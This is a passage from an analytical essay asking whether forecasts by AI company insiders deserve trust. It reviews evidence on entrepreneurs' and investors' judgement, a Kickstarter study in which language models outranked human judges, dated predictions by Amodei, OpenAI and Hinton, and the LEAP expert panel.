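If the accusation against Spagnuolo is true, he didn't need any intuition about what people search for. Google says he got the figures from a tool that all its employees could use, and his bets changed when the figures did. An OpenAI employee who knows that a browser will launch on Tuesday has the same kind of advantage. She could pass it on in one sentence, and it would be worthless after the launch. This is private information, not tacit knowledge, so a string of winning bets on launch dates isn't a good reason to trust someone's view of the 2030s.

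The internal markets forecast only slightly further ahead. Google's questions all resolved within the quarter, Ford's sales questions within weeks, and most of Koch's within about a month.

Prediction markets are also a poor place to bet on the distant future, even for someone who can forecast it accurately. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2035 costs 50 cents. An insider could instead put her 50 cents in a savings account at 4% interest and have about 71 cents after nine years. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she should buy the contract only if she thinks the chance is above 71%. The price could stay at 50 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 70%.

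## Founders and investors judging new ventures

Founders and early investors usually wait years to learn whether they were right about a company. Many say they have learned to recognise a good venture but cannot explain how. Some of the insiders who claim to see where AI is going are investors of this kind. Researchers have tested whether people can recognise good ventures by collecting judgements of new ventures and waiting to see how those ventures turned out.

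### What new owners thought of their chances

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. Half had owned the business for a year or more, and half were working on it at least 60 hours a week. The researchers asked them for the odds that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like yours" would.

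| Odds of success | Their own business | A similar business |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 or better | 95% of owners | 78% of owners |
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |

Only 5% thought that their own business had worse odds than similar ones.

In the earlier studies that Cooper and colleagues cite, between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within about five years. The comparison with the survey is rough, because a shop sold at a profit has changed hands but also succeeded, and the survey did not define success or say by when it should be judged. But loose definitions cannot explain why the owners rated their own firms so much higher than similar ones.

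Suppose that half of these businesses succeeded, regardless of what their owners predicted. The owners' forecasts would then have a Brier score of about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If each owner had instead given the odds she gave for similar businesses, the score would have been about 0.32, so on this assumption the owners already had a better forecast than the one they gave for themselves.

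Experience made little difference to how optimistic owners were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics, such as education, starting capital and having owned a business before, most of which earlier research had linked to success. Together they explained 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave. People who had owned a business before gave odds about 2 percentage points higher than people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Owners who had been in business for 16 months were as optimistic as those who had just started.

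Some experience may even make founders worse at forecasting. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites a study by Peterson and Wu which found that experience carrying out projects reduced entrepreneurs' ability to predict how long a product would take to reach the market.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it, and that entrepreneurs believe they control their own fate. They add that optimism may help a founder keep working through bad months. If so, a founder may be better off believing a wrong forecast. Her confidence is then a poor guide for anyone else, since she would sound much the same whether or not the business was going to succeed.

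### Mentors who read a short summary

Experienced people with no stake in a venture might judge it better. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) studied how 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives judged 537 ventures from short written summaries, without meeting the founders.

*Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) describes an earlier version of the study, with 652 ventures, in more detail. The ventures had joined a free mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Staff wrote a standardized summary of each venture, covering its business model, technology, target customers and current problems, but saying little about the founders. The service sent each summary to its active mentors, usually more than 100 people, who each decided whether to volunteer to work with the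 venture. On average, mentors volunteered for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about.

Scott and colleagues counted the mentors who volunteered for each venture and later checked which ventures had regular sales. The service gave each venture between two and four mentors at first, however many had volunteered, and did not tell the founders how many had. This makes it less likely that popular ventures did better because they got more help.

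In the 2015 version, 22.4% of the ventures reached regular sales. The chance was about 26% for a venture one standard deviation more popular with the mentors than average, so the mentors knew something about which ventures would succeed, but not a great deal.

*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* reports that the experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer websites and mobile apps, or business software. Where they succeeded, they were picking up more than the explicit facts the summaries gave about the venture and its founders. They seem to resemble Ryle's good chess player, who gets more out of the same maxims than a bad player does.

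The summary of a medical device can include much of what determines its future, such as whether the underlying science is sound and whether the founders have applied for a patent. In the 2015 version, the mentors' interest was most informative about ventures with this kind of documented research. But many teams may have the same idea for a restaurant-finding app, so its success probably depends more on who builds it and when, which the summaries mostly left out.

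Scott and colleagues note a similar split in earlier research. One study found that founders' abilities were the important factor, and 18 of its 21 firms were in information technology. Another found that firms kept their original business idea but replaced their managers, and half of its 50 firms were in biotechnology, telecoms or healthcare.

The experts may instead have failed with apps and software because nobody can predict these ventures at such an early stage. The service could have tested this by letting half of the mentors meet the founders before choosing. If those mentors had done better than the other mentors with software ventures, the missing information would have been something they could learn in person.

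The mentors' specialist knowledge also mattered less than one might expect. In the 2015 version, much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and the interest of mentors with doctorates had no predictive power. Few of the mentors were specialists, so the specialists' average opinion was noisier, and Scott and colleagues do not conclude that expertise does harm. They think the forecasts worked because each combined the views of many different people.

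### The case for gut feeling

Angel investors put their own money into companies at the earliest stage, often before there is a product to test. They expect to lose money on most of their investments and want the rare huge success, which they call a "homerun". *Managing the Unknowable* (Huang and Pearce, 2015) reports that even the best angels lose money on more than half of their investments, and that 7% of their investments bring in three-quarters of their returns.

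Huang and Pearce spent two years observing angel groups and interviewing their members. The investors divided what they knew about a venture into "hard data", such as market size and financial projections, and their impression of the founder. One said he formed the impression "sometimes within 5 seconds". When the two conflicted, most said they followed their impression of the founder.

An experiment with 135 other angels supported this, though the preference was slight. Investors who read about a weak business with an appealing founder would have invested $8,100 on average, compared with $7,100 for a strong business with an unappealing founder. They never saw the founders and formed their impressions from written quotations, including one from a founder who was three months behind on his house payments and had decided not to get a proper job. So at least some of what shapes an investor's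 gut feeling can be written down.

Huang and Pearce then tested whether investors' gut feelings were right. Ninety experienced angel investors watched five- to ten-minute videos of founders pitching at three leading American technology competitions. Three investors rated each of the 90 pitches, scoring the founder and the business on a five-point scale. About four years later, 78 of the ventures had survived and 51 had added staff. Six were "home runs", meaning that they had gone public, been bought on good terms or returned at least ten times an investor's money.

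The investors' impression of the founder predicted which ventures would be home runs, but their view of the business did not. Neither rating predicted survival or growth.

Huang and Pearce conclude that experienced angels can trust their gut when looking for homeruns, but that conclusion rests on only six companies. If the ratings were worthless and the 90 ventures were split into a better-rated and a worse-rated half, all six homeruns would land in the better half about 1% of the time, and five or more would land there about 10% of the time. Only the first result would be impressive. Huang and Pearce used regressions instead of this simple split, including one designed for rare events, but no method can get much certainty out of six successes, and a single sale falling through could have changed the conclusion.

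Oddly, the ratings also predicted huge success but not ordinary growth. Huang and Pearce think this suggests that angels have tuned their instincts to the huge successes they look for, but the pattern could also have arisen by chance.

Even if the result is right, it does not show that these people learned anything from investing, because nobody without experience rated the videos. Students might have picked the same founders. Within the group, more years of investing made no significant difference, although everyone had at least six years of experience.

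This is also hard to apply to AI, because an angel investor can profit from skill at judging people without being able to forecast technology. A founder who wins over three strangers on video will probably also win over customers, later investors and the company that eventually buys her out.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar and colleagues ran a test with more judges and a firmer outcome. In the autumn of 2025 they took 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards new products. Each project had a goal of at least $10,000. All had launched after the training cutoff of every language model in the study, so no model's training data could have included the results. The researchers publicly registered the forecasts before they knew how much the projects had raised.

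Everyone judged the projects from the same summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, the team and the risks. The summaries left out each project's name, any mention of Kickstarter and the money raised so far.

Nineteen language models each compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, predicting which project would raise more money. The researchers turned each model's 870 answers into a ranking by counting wins. They also recruited online 346 people with management experience, who each compared three pairs, and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three current MBA students or recent graduates, who had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital, ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

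The main score is the rank correlation between a forecast ranking and the ranking by money raised. It is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five, as a share of the real top five's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
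| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The managers and the worst investor did not clearly beat guessing on the first two measures. The gap between the best model and the best investor is less certain than it looks (p = 0.063), and it compares the best of nineteen models with the best of three investors. But the models averaged 0.51, so a typical model did slightly better than the best person. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

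In a second sample of 26 projects, which only the models judged, the correlations were a little lower and many of the same models did well.

The managers' 85% in the last column, which Csaszar and colleagues discuss at some length, may be weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. Their lead over the best investor on this measure may be due to a single product. Two products, a vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, raised 69% of all the money, so anyone who left either out of the top five could score about two-thirds at most.

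The list of projects also suggests that the task was easier than it sounds. Seventeen of the 30 were apps, websites or other software, and none of these raised more than $15,600, while eight of the 13 physical products did. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the software, and guessed at random within each group, would have put about 69% of the pairs in the right order, slightly better than the best investor. Nobody chose this rule in advance, so it benefits from hindsight. Still, a regular user of the site could probably have told the managers in one sentence that Kickstarter backers like gadgets, and that might have helped them more than their years of management experience did.

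Some of the models' advantage may come from information like this. Their training data presumably included accounts of thousands of crowdfunding campaigns, while the investors had worked on other kinds of deal.

### Could the tournament have detected tacit judgement?

Csaszar and colleagues fairly describe the view they were testing. Its defenders say good strategy needs new theories about how the world works, which nobody can extract from old data. They also say much of the knowledge behind good strategy is tacit and social, and that people acquire it through practice and direct involvement in events. On this view, a language model would give the wrong weight to the faint signals that matter most.

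Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute this view. Kickstarter projects come with standard information and produce results quickly, so they may not require this kind of judgement.

The defenders make two claims, and the tournament is a better test of the claim that an experienced investor might see more than others do in the same page. It could have detected this ability, but two of the three investors showed little sign of it. The mentors at MIT showed some of it, but only in certain industries.

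Or she might notice things that are not on the page, such as the founder dodging questions about the prototype. The tournament could not have detected this, because nobody met a founder. A person deciding whether to pledge money for a vacuum cleaner would also look at the pictures, but the summaries left out how the product looked. GPT-5 wrote them from the campaign pages, with instructions not to describe colours, layout or graphic design.

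The models beat people at a task that had already removed most of what the people might have been good at. This limits the result, but it is not evidence that people have useful judgement that the task left out. The obvious next step would be to let some of the investors question the founders for half an hour and see whether their rankings improved.

### An impression in a file

Banks have the same difficulty with loans. Economists who study lending call information *hard* if it is a number, such as a count of missed payments, that means the same thing to people who didn't collect it. The meaning of *soft* information, such as a loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest, depends on who gathered it and how.

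Suppose a bank asks its loan officers to rate each borrower's character from 1 to 5, and one officer gives a baker a 4. The file records the 4, but not that the baker brought up a bad year before anyone asked, or that the officer would change her mind if he lost his main customer. It also does not show how generously she rates. If she gives nearly everyone a 4 while a colleague saves it for the best borrowers, their 4s mean different things, but a manager at head office who sees only the number will treat them alike.

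This matters little if the officer decides herself, or if the baker has ten years of accounts that show the same thing. It matters more when someone far away decides and the borrower has no record, as is roughly true of a new company. The rating can also lose its meaning once people know what it is for, because if head office approves every 4, an officer who wants to make the loan will write a 4.

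Executives can correct for some of the unreliability in financial projections if they know the managers who made them. Huang and Pearce describe a study of large corporations by Joseph Bower, in which executives distrusted projections because any competent manager could make a project look good on paper. The executives learned which managers were usually too hopeful and adjusted for it. Investors dealing with strangers cannot do this. Huang and Pearce also cite a study of 722 funding requests to an American venture capital firm, in which the content of the business plans had no bearing on which ones the firm funded. The investors said they got the information they used through informal channels.

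Turning an impression into a number has advantages too. A bank can compare a loan officer's ratings with what her borrowers later did. It can also combine the ratings with hard data in a formula, and such formulas often beat an expert's overall judgement.

The angel investors' ratings of founders were numbers of this kind. An investor watched a pitch and recorded her feeling about the founder on a five-point scale. If Huang and Pearce's result is more than luck, the ratings kept enough of that feeling to predict which ventures would be home runs four years later. The investors also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86, so one investor's 4 meant much the same as another's.

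An investor could test her intuition about AI companies in the same way. She would rate every founder she meets, including the ones she turns down, and give the ratings to someone else before anyone knows how the companies will do. A few years later, that person could check whether the founders she rated highly had done better. This would be much better evidence of her judgement than one spectacular success, such as Aschenbrenner's stake in Anthropic, because it would include her misses.

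## Dated forecasts by the heads and staff of AI companies

The heads of AI companies leave no full record of their judgements, such as the one an investor would have if she wrote down a rating for every founder she met. They mostly make their forecasts in talks and interviews, so anyone grading the forecasts has to choose which ones to include.

The seven claims below are all dated and can be checked. Two proved too cautious, and both came from outside the leading companies. One is the median answer in a survey of 421 people, about three-quarters of whom said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Epoch AI published the scores. The other appears in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

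| When | Who | Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Wrong about the job |
| Around the start of 2025 | Median survey respondent | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will together have revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Too cautious: $30.4 billion |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Late: over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months |
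| March 2025 | Amodei | In twelve months, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | Not met at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Not met, but not yet overdue |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | Redwood Research, extending a trend | By the end of 2026, AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Too cautious: reached by May 2026 |

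### Ninety per cent of which code?

Amodei hedged the forecasts about code that he made at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all the code. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) that week repeated the twelve-month forecast without the "may".

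He did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* grades the forecast charitably, as a claim about code at Anthropic alone, and notes that it looks much worse as a claim about all professional programmers. Seven months after the talk, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that staff merged into Anthropic's shared code, with a minority of teams at around 90%. The figure for the whole company might also have been close to 90% if it counted all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away.

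Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that within Anthropic the prediction was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all the company's code, he said this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research concludes that Amodei's off-the-cuff statements deserve little trust, even on a question this simple, unless the company backs them with something official and precise.

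Anthropic's later essay *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. So 14 months after the talk, the company was apparently still short of 90%, and Amodei's forecast had been too fast by a factor of at least two. Redwood Research's guess of 9 to 15 months may also have been slightly too fast. But someone who ignored Amodei and expected little change would have been much further off than he was.

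Redwood Research interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as a chance of about 65% that six months would be enough. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor, but about one in three such forecasts should fail. If a sceptic had put the chance of a miss at 80%, compared with Amodei's 35%, the miss would have been 2.3 times as likely on the sceptic's view. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by 2.3 to 1. Redwood Research claims an advantage of about this size for its own view, though it admits that it never wrote down a full forecast.

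### A country of geniuses and an intern

In the same month, Anthropic sent the White House's science office a far bolder forecast, of "powerful AI". Amodei has defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

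At the Council on Foreign Relations, however, he said that models as intelligent as Nobel prize winners would arrive in "two years, three years, maybe four years", which means between March 2027 and March 2029. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%. The company's official date and its head's date therefore differed by up to two years, so critics and admirers can each judge whichever forecast suits them.

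Redwood Research proposes a test of Amodei's prediction. A system that fits his description could do practically all AI research without human help, as well as nearly all the scientific work and most of the office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. In late 2025, Redwood Research gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

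It also concluded that, for the forecast to stay on track, AI would have to automate research engineering at Anthropic completely, or almost completely, by December 2026. In August, Anthropic's automation index recorded no work done without human involvement, so automation would now have to increase very sharply within a few months.

OpenAI's claim turned out better. Its head, Sam Altman, announced the "research intern" as an internal goal and warned that the company might completely fail to reach it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. By "intern" it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

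A goal differs slightly from a forecast because a company can move staff and computers to a project that is falling behind. It can also decide what counts as an intern if nobody fixed the definition in advance. Still, OpenAI set its target month almost a year ahead, and by that month it had something that could roughly be called an intern.

### Wrong in both directions

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

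Hinton had helped to invent the methods behind neural networks, so he was well placed to predict that they would get good at spotting disease in scans. But he knew less about the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes talking to other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking responsibility for a diagnosis. Amodei has less of this problem with forecasts about programming, because he runs a company full of programmers.

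The revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that even with an up-to-date figure, the twofold or threefold annual growth that many of them assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold. These respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

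Redwood Research also underestimated how fast AI would improve. It extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete to the end of 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos reached the predicted length more than seven months early. But the same analysis was far more sceptical about powerful AI than Anthropic was, and so far that scepticism looks right.

### How the choice of list decides the verdict

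A critic could count only Hinton's remark and the two about code, and report that insiders were wrong three times out of three. In his talk, Amodei gave different examples. He recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and converse like a human. All of this happened, but he chose these examples afterwards, and people whose 2019 predictions failed are rarely invited to discuss them at think tanks.

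The date of grading also affects the results. A 2025 forecast that something will happen by 2026 can prove right or wrong in 2026. A forecast that it won't happen until 2030 can also prove wrong in 2026, if it happens early, but can't be confirmed until 2030. Any list of settled claims therefore includes cautious forecasts that have already failed and leaves out the ones that will succeed.

A fair list would need a selection rule fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, such as including every dated claim that the heads of five companies made in interviews during 2025. The seven claims here follow no such rule, so we would learn very little about insiders in general by counting how many came true.

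### The case against deferring to insiders

The best-known argument for ignoring company leaders is in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor. The programmer Willison (2024) called the essay the most insightful on AI he had seen in a long time.

For almost two years after the release of GPT-4, industry leaders assured people that making models bigger and training them on more data would keep improving them. Then news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Within about a month, many insiders were saying that progress would come from letting models think for longer before they answered. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that people who change their story this quickly have no special ability to predict the future.

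They find the reasons for trusting insiders weak. Companies do have unreleased models, but so many companies are close to the frontier that these models give any one of them a lead of a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Insiders used to hint that outsiders would be worried if they knew what the companies knew. But when whistleblowers came forward, most of what they said about the safety of the models was the same speculation as everyone else's, although they did reveal new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

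Technical expertise doesn't help much either, in their view. Universities have as much of it as companies, and extending a trend line takes very little expertise. Forecasts also depend on business and politics, which engineers tend to neglect. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, needed to know how far people would let them experiment on public roads.

Insiders also have a reason to say whatever suits their company. Ilya Sutskever promoted bigger models while he worked at OpenAI, which needed money to build them. He then founded a company that had much less money, and began to say that the age of scaling was over.

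The sudden change of story is weaker evidence than Narayanan and colleagues suggest. They say very little new information prompted it, but the companies had probably trained larger models and seen results that outsiders had not. If those results were disappointing, insiders had a good reason to change their minds and knew about the problem before the public did. They would then be better informed than the essay suggests, but also less honest if they kept promising progress in the meantime.

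### What happened after December 2024

The essay's own forecasts were fairly accurate. Narayanan and colleagues warned against declaring that bigger models had reached their limit, and said that longer thinking could bring rapid short-term gains, which it did. They also noticed that the new reasoning models were bad at working as agents, and thought this would be fairly easy to fix. Companies now use such agents to write most of their code. Narayanan and colleagues based these forecasts on public evidence, which supports their claim that outsiders can see about as far as insiders.

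They were less accurate about how useful AI would be. They called the link between better models and economic impact "extremely weak", and thought it might take a decade or more to build products that took full advantage of existing models. Over the following year, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. A reader who took the essay as a reason to expect slow sales would have been badly wrong, though customers may not have got their money's worth, and "full advantage" is a demanding standard.

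A few months' lead can matter because knowing how fast AI is improving can change a forecast for years ahead, even though secrets about what AI can do today quickly go out of date. METR used private data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the earlier period. If that pace lasted, the next three years would bring as much progress as six years at the old one. Someone who knew this would forecast those three years very differently, though she would still have to guess whether the pace would last.

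### Warnings against interest

Self-interest cannot explain everything that insiders say. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter warning about the speed of AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed, and they probably did not sign to please their managers.

Goldman's novice, who looks for signs of bias, should count this in the signers' favour. It is good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. People who expect fast progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company and to find its work alarming. A sales pitch and a warning can both rest on the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful, so the warning doesn't correct for the whole workforce being wrong about that. It may even help the company by making its product sound impressive.

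Colleagues discuss such letters before they sign, so 1,100 signatures are not 1,100 separate judgements. Nobody can score a signature later either, because it doesn't come with a probability.

### What 339 experts expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) deals with selective lists by asking everyone the same questions and keeping all the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since June 2025 and plans monthly rounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. Its co-authors include Narayanan and Philip Tetlock, whose study of political forecasters Kahneman and Klein drew on.

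The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The four groups of experts hardly differ. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that working in the industry gives people a special view of the future.

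However, only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had given higher forecasts than the other 56, the industry median would still fall among the 56, about two-thirds of the way up their ranked forecasts. So LEAP is good evidence that the wider industry thinks much as academics do, but it could easily miss an unusual view inside the leading laboratories. Employees with the most extreme views may also be less willing to answer a survey that takes 44 minutes a month.

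Murphy and colleagues find that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The gap remained in the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together these figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, whereas Amodei had given a 70% or 80% chance of something comparable by 2029.

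Some of the difference comes from the definitions. LEAP counts a system as artificial general intelligence only if it is commercially available and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The first version of the white paper misstated one of the panel's most quoted results. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The organisers corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

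The experts also disagree with company leaders about what powerful AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a LEAP survey from June and July 2026 about a world in which AI progress is rapid. The median expert expected developing economies in that world to grow by about 6% a year in 2050, close to their average in the 2000s. In 2024 Amodei had written that 20% a year would be a dream scenario for the developing world, and perhaps a goal to aim for. Some panellists feared that AI would take away the factory jobs through which poor countries usually get richer. Narayanan and colleagues trust insiders least on AI's effects on society, because knowing how to build a model doesn't help much with such questions.

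### Are the experts too slow?

LEAP's organisers think the median expert has been substantially underestimating progress. Their main example, from late 2025, is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

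A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's lead was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% might be able to solve anywhere from about 15% to 58% of similar problems.

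The same thing happened in the spring of 2026. When a new round opened on 20 April, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos. Until then, an Anthropic employee who had already worked with the model would have had good reason to give a higher forecast than the panel did.

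These early results exaggerate how much the experts underestimate progress. The best score on a test can only rise, so forecasts that are too low are proved wrong first. Suppose the panel's forecasts for 2030 are too low on five tests and too high on another five. By the end of 2026, AI might have passed two of the low forecasts. The only two forecasts settled by then would both be underestimates, even though the panel had no overall bias in that direction.

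The survey that Epoch AI scored avoids this problem because nobody scored the forecasts before the end of 2025. It covered five tests of AI ability, and the median forecast was almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. The respondents expected faster progress than most people do, so they may have been better than LEAP's experts at forecasting it. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on several tests, so LEAP's organisers are probably right about the direction of the error.

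The experts' dates for human-level AI are not necessarily too late by a similar amount. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the year's results no better than people who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict that AI will do well on tests and still think tests are a poor guide to when it will replace workers.

The experts have moved slightly towards the leaders' view. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a 2025 question that asked for a forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

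The rounds published since June 2026 have not been scored yet, but one forecast has already come close to being resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

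### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of the people who built and argued about nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a theory about who is most confident in a technology. The engineers doubted official claims of accuracy because they knew the assumptions and awkward test results behind them. Opponents of the missiles and people who preferred bombers also had doubts. The most confident people were those who were committed to the missiles but did not build them, such as the programme's managers, who heard the engineers' conclusions without most of the doubts.

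This middle group sits in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. MacKenzie called the dip the *certainty trough*. He sketched the curve from what he had seen, not from measurements. Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, later argued that builders can also become too attached to their own models to notice their faults, and that scientists in neighbouring fields may be better critics.

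If the trough exists in AI, executives, investors and enthusiasts should be more certain than the researchers who train the models. Some evidence fits this. METR reported that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of much of the private evidence about faster progress, while Amodei called his forecast about code "absolutely true". But these were different questions, a year apart. Amodei also helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it isn't clear that he should be grouped with the executives rather than the researchers. And he told his audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI might stop improving within months and that people might then laugh at him for ten years.

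Hinton was as close to the technology as anyone, yet he found the future of radiology "completely obvious". He fits MacKenzie's theory only if we measure how far he was from hospital work. Results from Google's prediction markets conflict with the theory, since people working on a project were more optimistic about it than experienced engineers elsewhere in the company. But they were betting on deadlines, and people can be unrealistic about a deadline while having many doubts about the technology.

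None of this measures certainty directly. An early date for human-level AI is not a sign of certainty either, because someone can give 2030 as her best guess and add that it might easily be 2060.

LEAP often asks its members for a range as well as a best guess, and it records where they work. Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from their uncertainty about their own answers, and the other half from disagreement between them. They could use the data to check whether the 20 members from the leading companies give wider ranges than the rest of the industry group, as MacKenzie would predict. Twenty people is a small sample, and the researchers would also need to ask which of the 20 train models.

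## A tournament in which experts and forecasters argued in writing

Three years before it started LEAP, its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which it asked experts and skilled generalists to persuade each other in writing. It recorded their forecasts before and after the argument, so the tournament could show whether an AI expert could persuade an outsider by explaining her view. LEAP cannot show this because its members answer their questions separately.

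Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers, had been comparing specialists with generalists for decades. In his study of political forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein drew on, specialists' long-range forecasts were no more accurate than those of newspaper readers. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it with the Good Judgment Project, a team of thousands of online volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that each year the project named its most accurate 2% of volunteers "superforecasters" and put them on teams together.

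Superforecasters earned that name on questions that were settled fairly soon, such as who would win a foreign election. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the average question in one large comparison was open for 214 days. It also cites later work by Tetlock in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than on questions two years ahead or less. Nobody knows how well superforecasters or experts can forecast the year 2100.

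### Five million words

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI.

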